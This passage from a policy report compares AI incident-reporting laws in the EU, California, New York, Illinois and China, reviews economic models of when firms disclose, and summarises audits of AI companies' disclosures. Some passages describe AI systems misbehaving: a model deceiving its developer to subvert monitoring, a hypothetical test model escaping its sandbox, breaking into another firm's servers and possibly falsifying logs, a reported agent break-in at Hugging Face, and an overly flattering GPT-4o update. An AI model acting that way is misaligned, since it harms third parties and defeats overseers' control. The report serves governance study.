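A company that does not sign the Code must still report serious incidents without undue delay, and must show the Commission that it complies with Article 55 by other adequate means. It has no fixed deadlines, so it cannot defend itself by showing that it met them. The Commission may well use the Code's deadlines to judge what counts as undue delay, though the Act does not require it to.

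A company that signs the Code and meets every deadline in it has good evidence of compliance, but the Commission could still find against it. According to the European Parliament's research service, only official technical standards create a presumption that a company has complied, and by October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

The Act requires authorities to protect the trade secrets and other confidential information they receive. To reassure companies, the Code also states that "reporting of a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing". The Commission can still open an investigation because of what a report contains, so this statement does not give companies a safe harbour.

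### California's SB 53

California's law covers frontier developers, which it defines as those that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's figure. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill shortly before it passed, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and whoever has them can run the model.
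2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few specific things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control. A fall in a company's share price does not count towards the $1 billion.

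Three of the four kinds of incident require that someone was harmed, and the fourth requires deception. Earlier versions of the bill were stricter, but according to the committee, amendments limited some kinds of incident to those that result in harm, removed a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The changes responded to opponents' objections, and they explain much of what the law missed in its first year.

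Under the statute, as reproduced by the legal research service Counsel Stack, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The report to the office need only include the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. The developer can amend the report later. Members of the public can also file reports. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

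The reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act, so journalists and competitors cannot obtain them by request. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and governor an annual summary of anonymised, aggregated information from the reports. If only two or three developers report in a year, the summary may have to be very general to keep them anonymous. The office and the attorney general can pass individual reports to the federal government and to state agencies after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. The section does not require them to warn other developers or the victim, and it does not stop the attorney general from using a report against the company that filed it.

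Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, even if no incident has occurred. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer proposes another reasonable schedule. The law also protects employees with safety responsibilities who report certain dangers or violations. These summaries and employee reports could alert the state to problems that don't meet the definition of an incident.

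How well this works depends on the officials who apply it. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that California still has to decide how to triage incident information and which companies the rules should cover. Each year from 2027, the state's technology department must recommend any changes to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It has no such duty for the definition of a critical safety incident, which the events of 2026 tested most.

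### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's law and covers nearly the same four kinds of incident. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, sets out the final text. A frontier developer has 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, far less time than California allows.

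The 72 hours start either when the company determines that a critical safety incident has occurred or when it learns facts sufficient to support a reasonable belief that one has. The second condition limits a company's ability to postpone the deadline by delaying its decision. The state can argue, for example, that the engineers knew enough on Monday even if the lawyers did not reach a conclusion until Friday. The company and the state may still disagree about what counts as a reasonable belief, and the evidence will mostly be in the company's own messages and logs.

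As in California, a company must disclose an imminent risk of death or serious injury to the police or a public safety agency within 24 hours. It must still report to the new office within the 72 hours. The office can share reports with other agencies, including the attorney general. Its annual summaries, which begin in January 2028, must omit anything that would compromise trade secrets or security.

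The penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The attorney general enforces them, and private parties cannot sue under the Act. All frontier developers must report incidents, but the penalties for failing to report apply only to large ones, and California's law has the same gap. A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue could therefore fail to report without facing these penalties, although few companies that size can afford to train a frontier model.

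New York's office can also write regulations, including rules on what a company must report after an incident, and could use them to require better information than California's short form provides. Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, matches New York's 72-hour deadline and January 2027 start. A developer doing business in all three states will in practice have to work to 72 hours, since it would make little sense to prepare a report for New York and then wait another 12 days before sending it to California.

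### China's deadlines in hours

China's deadlines are much shorter, but they come from general cybersecurity rules. Since November 2025, operators of critical information infrastructure have had one hour to report cybersecurity incidents that are "relatively major" or worse, and most other network operators have had four hours. An AI company that runs an online service is a network operator, so an attack on its systems can trigger the duty. Dangerous medical advice from a chatbot would not ordinarily trigger it, because nothing has gone wrong with the network. The short deadlines suit system failures and data leaks, which operators can usually recognise quickly. They would be harder to apply to a model's misbehaviour, because the company may need days to work out whether there has been an incident.

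### Federal law and the state duties

The United States has no federal counterpart to these duties. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found only general laws that apply to some AI incidents. A company with publicly traded shares must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information. A company that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may not have to report it under any of these laws if there is no breach, no effect on investors and no harm to consumers. Members of Congress have introduced a bill to require reports of dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight.

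California's law allows for a possible future federal reporting system. The Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to or stricter than the state's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard, and California treats it as complying with the state duty for as long as it meets that standard. If the developer fails to meet it, it breaks California law. New York's office has a similar power to accept federal rules.

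The reference to guidance documents means that California can penalise a developer for not following federal guidance that is normally voluntary, once the state has designated it and the developer has opted in. The practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October 2026 are an obvious candidate for designation, since they define control incidents more broadly than SB 53 defines critical ones. But they let companies decide whether to report, so they are probably not equivalent to a duty to report within 15 days. The process that the White House task force is designing might come closer.

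The federal standard also need not involve reporting to California. If most developers chose a federal channel, the state's Office of Emergency Services would receive fewer reports, and its annual summaries would become less informative because they cover only the incidents it has reviewed.

Federal pre-emption would go further, because it would displace the state laws whether or not the states agreed. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and called for federal legislation to override them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and the state duties survived into late 2026. New York completed its Act in March, although the administration preferred a single national standard, and California was still putting SB 53 into practice in November.

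A federal law could replace the state duties with stronger ones, weaker ones or none. Companies fairly complain about having to follow several definitions and deadlines, but a single national duty would solve that problem as well as having no duty would. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections, partly because of voters' concerns about AI, according to reporting summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. That may make it harder to pass a law that removes the state duties without replacing them.

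### The duties compared

| | EU, Article 73 | EU, Article 55 and the Code | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Serious incident: any of four grave harms | The same definition; the Code adds a deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches | Four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require harm | Closely follows California |
| **Reporter** | Providers of high-risk systems | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | The same threshold |
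| **Recipient** | National authority, or the AI Office for some systems | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| **Clock** | 2, 10 or 15 days from awareness | "Without undue delay"; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days for signatories | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
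| **Confidentiality** | Authorities must protect trade secrets | The same | Exempt from public records requests; anonymised summaries from 2027 | Office may share with other agencies; anonymised summaries from 2028 |
| **Maximum penalty** | Set by member states; €15 million or 3% of turnover where the AI Office supervises | €15 million or 3% of turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
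| **In effect** | August 2026, but no system counts as high-risk until December 2027 | August 2025; fines since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

### One incident under each law

Suppose a developer is testing the hacking ability of an unreleased model. The model gets out of the test environment, breaks into an outside firm's servers and copies some of its customer records. The firm's service keeps running and nobody is hurt. The developer notices two days later and deletes the copy.

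Article 73 does not apply, because the model is not part of a high-risk system on the market. Whether Article 55 applies is much less clear. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reported that nobody could be sure how this exemption applies when a model escapes a supposedly contained test and affects real systems. The developer would argue that it was running an internal test, and the Commission could reply that the test stopped being internal when the model entered someone else's servers. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows a separate exemption for models whose sole purpose is scientific research, but a company that intends to sell the model could hardly rely on it.

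OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face was a similar case. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, concluded that it was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Whether an incident is reportable could depend a good deal on the models involved. The agents in the Hugging Face case ran on GPT-5.6 Sol as well as an unreleased model, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026) in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The testing exemption is harder to invoke if one of the models is already on the EU market. The developer in the invented case has only an unreleased model, so it has a stronger argument for not reporting.

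If Article 55 does apply, the next question is whether the theft caused one of the four harms. The stolen records contain personal data, so the Commission could point to an infringement of fundamental rights. If the model had copied only source code, the Commission would have to show serious harm to property, which is hard to establish when the owner still has the code. A signatory of the Code would also have to consider the five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches. It is unclear whether that limit makes such a breach reportable in itself or only sets the deadline for a breach that already meets the Act's definition. A cautious signatory would report within five days of learning that its model was involved, while a company outside the Code could more easily argue that it did not have to report.

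In California the developer probably does not have to report the incident. Two of the four kinds of reportable incident require a death or injury, and there was none. The third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, and the damage was far below that scale. The fourth is deception by the model. If the model only found a weakness in the test environment, it deceived nobody. If it falsified its logs to keep the developer from noticing, the exclusion for tests would probably not apply, because a hacking test is not designed to elicit that behaviour. The developer would still have to decide whether the episode demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk, and it has an obvious interest in the answer.

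New York's law would give much the same result from January 2027, because its 72-hour limit would not apply to an event that didn't meet the definition. Illinois's law would presumably do the same where its definitions match. In China, the outside firm would have to report the intrusion within hours if it was serious enough under the cybersecurity rules.

The firm may also have duties under other laws. EU data protection law generally requires it to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, and American state laws may require it to tell its customers. But the firm can do this only if it knows about the intrusion, and the AI Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not require the developer to tell it.

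## Economic models and experiments on when firms disclose

A reporting duty makes a difference only where companies would otherwise keep quiet. In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued that companies would often disclose voluntarily, because customers assume the worst about a company that hides its record. Economists have since tried to explain why companies still keep quiet. Most of this research concerns consumer products or computer security, so how far it applies to AI depends on which of its assumptions hold there.

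### The unravelling argument

Suppose five companies sell similar products, with safety ratings from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). Each company knows its own rating and can prove it. Buyers know only that the ratings run from 1 to 5.

1. If every company stays silent, buyers assume the average rating, 3. The companies rated 4 and 5 lose by this, so they publish.
2. Buyers now know that the silent companies have ratings of 1, 2 and 3, with an average of 2. The company rated 3 publishes.
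3. The average of the remaining two is 1.5, so the company rated 2 publishes.
4. Only the company rated 1 is still silent, and buyers can work out its rating.

Economists call this process unravelling. If it happened with AI incidents, a reporting duty would be nearly pointless, since customers would already assume that a silent developer had the worst record.

The unravelling argument requires that every company knows its rating, that buyers know this, that proof costs nothing and that buyers draw the right conclusion from silence. AI incidents fit these conditions badly. A developer can prove that an incident happened by publishing its logs, but can hardly prove that none did, so the safest developer cannot start the unravelling. Unravelling also depends on how customers react, but the victim of an AI incident may be an outsider, as Hugging Face was. Customers may not pay more for a model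 that doesn't interfere with other people's servers.

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested in a laboratory whether people draw the right conclusion from silence. A sender had private information and chose whether to reveal it to a receiver, who then had to act. The researchers also asked players about their beliefs. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to do, and those expectations were right on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they had repeated feedback.

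AI customers seldom get such feedback, because a customer who trusts a silent developer may never learn what it withheld. A large company buying AI services presumably asks harder questions than a player in a simple game, but even a few trusting buyers may weaken the pressure on firms to disclose. *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure* shows in a theoretical model that when a small fraction of consumers always assume a product is very safe, profits rise for safer and less safe products alike, and firms have less incentive to disclose.

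A column on VoxEU, an economics website, concludes that policymakers should help customers "understand the sound of silence". For AI incidents, a regulator could publish a list of developers that have filed no reports. Customers would still have to guess whether those developers had no incidents or had some that they failed to notice or hid.

### Reporters pay and rivals gain

Much of the benefit of an incident report goes to other developers, who can look for the same fault in their own systems, while the company that reports bears the expense and risk. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing*, firms keep security information to themselves because they worry about breaking privacy or antitrust law, helping competitors, and seeing their sales or share price fall. Competitors can also use what a firm shares without contributing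 anything in return, which economists call free riding.

*The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015) cites a study in which firms lost an average of 2.1% of their market value within two days of announcing a security breach.

Free riding can prevent sharing even when reports cause no embarrassment. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models two firms that each protect a set of confidential data. Each firm spends money on security until one more dollar would reduce its expected losses by only a dollar. In the simplest version of the model, if one firm shares half of its security information, the other benefits as if it had itself spent half of what the first firm spent.

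A made-up example shows why a firm might be tempted to stop sharing information. Suppose each of two firms would spend 10 on protection on its own. If both share half of what they know, each spends about 6.7, gets another 3.3 worth of protection from its partner, and is as safe as before. If one firm stops sharing but still receives information, its partner must spend 10 again. Half of that spending benefits the firm that stopped, so that firm needs to spend only 5. Breaking the agreement saves it 1.7 and costs its partner 3.3. The partner has the same incentive to stop sharing, and if both do, each spends 10 again.

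Gordon and colleagues prove that two firms' total costs would fall if someone could enforce information sharing at no cost, but that neither firm shares anything if each can choose how much to share. Their model leaves out competition by assuming that a firm gains nothing when the other suffers a breach. AI developers compete for the same customers, so they could be even more tempted to keep quiet.

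Sharing information does not always make firms safer, because a firm that receives it may spend less on its own security. In one of the paper's examples, the firm cuts its spending so much that its chance of a breach rises slightly, from 0.185% to 0.194%. An AI developer might similarly cut back its own testing if it expected competitors to warn it of problems.

As a remedy, Gordon and colleagues suggest that the organisation running the exchange charge each firm for its partner's losses, so that the firm cares about them as much as its own. Each firm would also receive a fixed payment equal to the losses expected under ideal sharing. The organisation would have to verify the cost of every breach, which is difficult for stolen data and probably harder for a model that has misled its developer.

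### When sharing pays

The prediction that firms share nothing is too pessimistic for AI, since members of the Frontier Model Forum exchange jailbreaks and other warnings. Gal-Or and Ghose (2005) offer a possible explanation in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*. In their model, two competitors first decide how much to invest in security and how much information to share, then set their prices.

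Sharing is risky because the information may leak and frighten customers. The paper mentions a software company that in 2003 broke off relations with CERT, a government-sponsored centre for reporting security problems. The company claimed that CERT had passed its information to third parties. But customers may trust both firms more if they know that the two cooperate on security. When the firm receiving the information becomes more attractive to customers, it can raise its price, and the firm that shared can then raise its price too.

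How much the firms share depends on the market:

- **Customers' trust.** Cooperation has to increase demand. If a firm's sharing reduces demand for its competitor's product, neither firm shares anything.
- **Similarity of the products.** Firms share more when customers can easily switch between them, because they then have more to gain from softening price competition.
- **Size.** Larger firms share more, because they earn the benefit on more sales.
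- **Sensitivity to price.** Firms share less when customers buy much less in response to higher prices.
- **Effect on a competitor's costs.** Firms have less reason to share if the information lowers a competitor's cost for each unit it sells, since the competitor can then undercut them.

Some of this fits frontier AI well. The developers are large, their products are similar, and an accident at one company could damage trust in all of them. But customers might respond to an accident by moving to a competitor, which would give developers less reason to help each other avoid accidents. Determining which effect is stronger requires empirical evidence from outside the model.

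Even in favourable conditions, the firms in the model never share everything, and they share less than would be best for society. An industry body that coordinates sharing to maximise its members' joint profits does better than firms acting alone, but it still arranges too little sharing because it ignores the benefit to customers. Gal-Or and Ghose would therefore encourage such bodies but not let them coordinate prices. This supports having an organisation like the Frontier Model Forum, but not relying on it alone.

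A code can also exclude free riders. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that only developers that contribute safety information should receive it from others. The scheme covers near misses, and would share commercially sensitive details about how companies develop and deploy models only with governments. IAPS's summary of the paper, which has the same title, describes a further proposal in which developers pay a deposit and get it back gradually if they take part in good faith. Both ideas penalize developers that contribute nothing. Under either one, a developer could still report minor problems and withhold embarrassing ones unless someone can check whether its reports are complete.

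### The incentive not to look

A company can report only what it knows, and it can often choose how much to find out. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models companies that must pay to learn how dangerous their products are. This changes the unravelling argument, because a silent company may simply not have investigated.

Suppose ten companies have safety ratings from 1 to 5, two at each rating, and only one of each pair has tested its product. If disclosure is voluntary, the tested companies rated 3, 4 and 5 publish their results. The five untested companies, whose average rating is 3, stay silent along with the tested companies rated 1 and 2. The average rating of these seven is about 2.6, so the two companies with bad results do better by staying silent, and unravelling stops.

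These rules give a company a reason to test, because it can publish a good result and withhold a bad one. If buyers pay in proportion to the rating they expect, a company that tests earns 3.4 on average, compared with 2.6 for one that does not.

Now suppose the law requires companies to publish every result. A company that tests earns 3 on average, because its rating could be anything from 1 to 5. A company that does not test also earns 3, because buyers no longer suspect it of hiding a result. Testing brings in no extra money, so a company that has to pay for the test will not run it.

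In Polinsky and Shavell's fuller model, a company with a duty to disclose still benefits from testing because it can adjust its price to the result, but it always benefits less than it would under voluntary disclosure. A duty therefore gives buyers all the information companies have, but leads companies to learn less. Polinsky and Shavell prove that either system can be better for society, but they could not find a simple rule for when each one is.

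Liability for the harm changes the result only if it is strict. Under a negligence rule, companies pay only if they were careless, so in the model they take proper care, pay nothing and have the same reasons as before to avoid testing. Under strict liability, they pay for all harm, however careful they were. Customers then don't need to worry about the risk, because they expect full compensation, and it makes no difference whether disclosure is voluntary or compulsory. If customers can take precautions, companies have a reason to reveal bad news, since doing so may reduce the harm they must pay for.

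The assumption that victims are fully compensated fits the worst AI incidents poorly. A developer might not have enough money to pay for a catastrophe, and victims cannot sue the developer if they don't know which model caused the damage. *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure* also finds that the choice between compulsory disclosure and liability depends on whether the firm faces substantial liability for the harm.

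AI developers could plausibly have an incentive not to look for incidents, because several legal deadlines start only when the company becomes aware of one. A developer that seldom searches its agents' logs will have fewer incidents to report. But it also has reasons to search them, since customers do not want agents that ignore instructions, and an unrepaired fault may cause a worse incident later. Polinsky and Shavell accept that compulsory disclosure would be best if regulators could perfectly control how much companies investigate. They doubt that regulators know enough to do so, and point out that American rules require manufacturers to test bicycle brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds but not for a heavier one. The EU's Code of Practice partly addresses the problem by requiring companies to look for incidents, but its effect depends on how seriously they search.

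### Fines and audits

A duty to report has little force if nobody checks. Laube and Böhme modelled two firms that must report security breaches to an authority, which warns other firms and audits some of those that report nothing. A report costs the firm *q*, including paperwork and lost reputation. If an audit uncovers an unreported breach, the firm bears that cost anyway and also pays a fine, *S*. It will report a breach it knows about if the probability of an audit is at least:

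*q* / (*q* + *S*)

If the fine equals the cost of reporting, the authority has to audit half of all firms. Germany had about 80,000 firms with more than 50 employees in 2012, so a law covering all of them would have required about 40,000 audits in each period. A larger fine would reduce that number. Without audits, no fine is large enough in this model, because a firm that doesn't report never has to pay it.

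Larger fines also hurt honest firms, because an auditor who finds an unreported breach cannot tell whether the firm concealed it or never noticed it. Laube and Böhme assume for their calculations that detection systems miss 20% of breaches. They conclude that compulsory reporting is most useful when breaches spread easily from firm to firm, reporting costs little and firms detect breaches reliably. The authority must also be good at turning reports into useful warnings, but Laube and Böhme found no empirical evidence that authorities are.

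The number of audits is a much smaller problem for frontier AI, because there are so few developers that a regulator could audit them all. The quality of the audits is more doubtful. In the economic model, an audit finds every breach. A real auditor would have to search a huge number of actions by AI agents, using logs that the developer chose to keep, and might not recognise an AI model's deception even when reading the log that recorded it.

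A companion paper, Laube and Böhme's *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities*, examines what happens to investment when firms also pay for breaches they failed to notice. Firms then spend too much on detecting breaches and too little on preventing them. The incentive not to look arises in the other model because ignorance excuses firms there. California's law is closer to that model, since its deadline runs from discovery. New York's excuses ignorance a little less, because a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred is enough to start the deadline.

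### An invented example with ten labs

The following example is invented, and its numbers have no empirical basis. It combines free riding, fines and the incentive not to look.

Suppose ten AI labs use similar methods, and one has had an incident that it will discover only if it investigates. Reporting the incident would lower that lab's payoff by 5 and raise the payoff of each of the other nine by 1. The ten labs would be better off by 4 in total, but under a code with no penalties the lab would lose nothing by not reporting, so it does not report.

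Suppose the law now sets a fine of 60 for failing to report a known incident, and a lab that doesn't report has a one-in-ten chance of being caught. The expected fine is 6 and reporting costs 5, so a lab that already knows about the incident will report it.

But the lab first has to decide whether to look. Suppose that finding the incident is worth 3 to the lab, because it can repair the fault. If the lab looks, it gains 3 but then has to spend 5 on the report, which leaves it 2 worse off than if it hadn't looked. The duty to report known incidents therefore makes the lab stop looking for incidents.

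A safe harbour can change this. If legal protection cuts the cost of a report from 5 to 2, the lab's gain of 3 from looking exceeds that cost by 1, so it now looks and reports. Aviation has similar protections for people who report.

The table shows what the lab gains or loses by each course of action, with its best choice in bold.

| Rule | Look and report | Look and stay silent | Do not look |
|---|---|---|---|
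| Code without penalties | −2 | **3** | 0 |
| Duty with a fine | −2 | −3 | **0** |
| Duty with a fine and a safe harbour | **1** | −3 | 0 |
| Safe harbour without a duty | 1 | **3** | 0 |
| Duty that also fines ignorance | **−2** | −3 | −6 |

With these numbers, the plain duty is worse than the code, because nobody learns anything under the duty, while under the code the lab at least repairs its own fault. A safe harbour without a duty does not work either, because even a small loss from reporting is more than the lab loses by staying silent. This is a reason to doubt that leniency alone will bring in many reports, and the doubt extends to the 12 months of reduced federal liability that administration officials have urged for AI developers.

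Fining a lab for failing to report an incident it did not know about also makes it look for incidents and report them, if the chance of discovery is still one in ten. But a lab that searched carefully and missed the incident would face the same fine as one that never searched. A legislator could soften this by fining only labs that failed to make a reasonable search, although a regulator would then have to judge what was reasonable.

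The table does not include the safe harbour's effect on victims. If the safe harbour saves the lab 3 by preventing victims from suing, they may be worse off by 3. The other labs still gain 9 from the report, so the arrangement is worthwhile overall in this example, though the victims bear the loss. A safe harbour that only kept the report out of court, and let victims sue on other evidence, would leave them better off but protect the lab less.

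The reciprocity rule that Kolt and colleagues propose is another way to encourage labs to report. Suppose all ten labs have an incident to report, and only those that report receive the others' reports. If all ten report, each spends 5 and receives nine reports worth 1 each, so it gains 4. A lab gains from reporting only if at least six others also report. Such a code could therefore last once most labs had joined, but the first few to report would lose money.

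The difference between maximum fines in California and the EU could lead developers to very different choices. Suppose a report would cost a developer $10 million in lost contracts and legal exposure. California's maximum fine is $1 million, so by Laube and Böhme's formula silence is cheaper unless the chance of discovery is at least 91%. In the EU, a company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €300 million. If a report cost that company €10 million, a 3.3% chance of discovery would make reporting cheaper. Regulators may impose less than the maximum, which would raise both percentages. But the formula leaves out the extra loss of trust when the public learns that a company hid an incident, and a large developer may fear that more than a $1 million fine.

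## Audits of what AI companies report

The economic models predict that companies will publish what makes them look careful and withhold much of the rest. Several groups of researchers have compared AI companies' actions with their promises or with what the law requires. These audits rely on published documents, so they measure disclosure better than conduct.

### Scoring the White House commitments

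Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies that had made those commitments by July 2024. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' wording. Two researchers separately answered every question for every company, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. The two agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the commitments' vague wording.

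The average score was 53%, and scores ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, averaging 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Membership may have helped, since the Forum publishes guidance on meeting such commitments. But its members are also leading developers, which probably publish more about their models anyway.

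Four of the questions concern information sharing. All 16 companies belonged to an information-sharing forum, because all had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, then the federal office for testing AI models. Only seven belonged to a forum that demonstrably shares information about risks. Nine shared information with other companies, and two (OpenAI and Anthropic) shared non-public information with the government.

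Even those two earned the point for agreements that let the government test their models. None of the 30 questions covers reporting incidents, because the commitments didn't specify which events a company should report, so a company could have scored 100% without ever reporting one.

The companies did worse on their promise to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, for example by paying bounties. They averaged 34%, and eight scored zero. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their models' weights, but they may have had good security reasons not to describe those protections. It is harder to explain why a company wouldn't mention bounties, since they attract reports only if people know about them.

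Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, so a company with a low score may have kept its promises without publishing evidence. They recommend that signatories of future commitments report publicly, perhaps after six months, on what they did to meet each one. They also describe an earlier check by *MIT Technology Review*, which asked the first seven signatories what they had done. Six replied, and the magazine found less evidence of progress on information sharing than on testing and watermarking. The two methods have different weaknesses, so their agreement on this point makes it more credible.

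### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts grade nine companies on six areas of safety. The newest edition came out in July, but its evidence ends on 3 June, before the Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's framework for reporting misalignment.

One of the index's 37 indicators covers reporting serious incidents and notifying governments. It counts towards a single grade for information sharing, along with nine other indicators, such as whether a company publishes the standing instructions it gives its models and whether it has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. Each expert decides how to weight the indicators, so a B+ for information sharing does not mean that a company is good at reporting incidents.

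| Company | What the index found on notifying authorities | Grade for information sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A procedure for identifying reportable incidents, assembling a response team and meeting legal deadlines | B+ |
| OpenAI | No written policy of notifying outsiders when a model exceeds its risk threshold in testing | B− |
| Google DeepMind | "Aims" to tell governments if a model reaches a critical level of capability and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety | B− |
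| Meta | Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, "as appropriate" | D+ |
| xAI | Nothing found | D |
| Mistral | Nothing found | D− |
| Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek | No company commitments listed; Chinese rules require providers to report unlawful AI-generated content | D, D and D− |

Anthropic's entry is the main change. In the previous edition, from winter 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. The Anthropic document it now cites dates from February 2026, a month after California's law took effect, and refers to that law and to the EU's AI Act. This is modest evidence that legal duties change what companies write down, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic reports more incidents as a result.

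OpenAI's entry comes from a Future of Life Institute survey that asked whether companies had a formal policy of notifying authorities when testing shows that a model exceeds the company's own threshold for unacceptable risk, even if they never release it. OpenAI chose "No policy". The question was about dangerous models, not incidents, and OpenAI had already accepted the incident deadlines in the EU's Code of Practice, as had Mistral and xAI, for which the table shows nothing. But unreleased models can also do harm, as the Hugging Face case showed a few weeks later, and the index recommends that OpenAI commit to notifying authorities when a model crosses a threshold.

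Five of the nine companies answered the survey: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai. One question was about emergency readiness. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, ticked every option, including a live drill in the past year, a round-the-clock duty roster and a 24-hour protocol for contacting government agencies. OpenAI wrote that it has escalation thresholds and staff on call, and that it had withdrawn an update to its GPT-4o model after finding it overly flattering. The Future of Life Institute cannot verify such answers and assumes they are true. Z.ai has published no safety framework, so outsiders have little to compare its answers with.

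The index also credits Anthropic and OpenAI with regular public reports on misuse. It lists nine from OpenAI between February 2024 and February 2026, on subjects such as covert influence campaigns and the accounts OpenAI banned for running them. These reports help other companies facing the same attackers. They also show the developer catching wrongdoers, whereas a report on its own model's misbehaviour shows a failure. OpenAI had published misuse reports for more than two years before it adopted a framework for reporting misalignment. That order fits Jin, Luca and Martin's laboratory finding that people reveal favourable information and withhold the rest, although misalignment may simply have become more pressing in 2026.

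### What companies say about monitoring

Sidhu and colleagues examined the published safety and security frameworks of 11 developers to see how the companies say they monitor their systems after release. The table shows how many of the 11 describe each practice clearly, mention it only vaguely or leave it out.

| Practice | Clear | Vague | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channels through which users can report problems | 6 | 0 | 5 |
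| Bounties for finding flaws | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Monitoring of users | 7 | 0 | 4 |
| Monitoring of what the model produces | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Channels through which employees can raise concerns | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Tracing models or their output in other companies' products | 2 | 0 | 9 |

About half of the companies also describe a dedicated procedure for responding to incidents and investigating them.

The last row of the table matters most for the deadlines in the EU's Code of Practice, which start only when a developer learns that its model was involved in an incident. If another company builds a product on the model and the product harms someone, the developer may not find out for months. Only Microsoft and Nvidia clearly describe ways to track their technology once others are using it. Microsoft offers its customers a tool for monitoring the applications they build, and Nvidia says its models embed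 watermarks in their output.

Sidhu and colleagues caution that published frameworks do not reveal everything a company does, and comparing their findings with the index confirms this. They found that OpenAI's framework lacked detail about incident response, but OpenAI gave the Future of Life Institute a fairly specific description of its process. They rated Meta as vague on bounties, but Meta gets credit in the index for bounties that cover catastrophic risks. Audits of the same company can differ because they use different documents.

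### Checking incidents against the rules

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, started from incidents instead of company documents. They narrowed the 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database to 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026, leaving out scams, deliberate misuse, misinformation and copyright disputes. They then used automated text analysis to look for signs that someone had followed nine provisions from the EU's AI Act, its data protection law (the GDPR) and NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. Words about a recall or shutdown, for instance, counted as evidence that a company had withdrawn its system.

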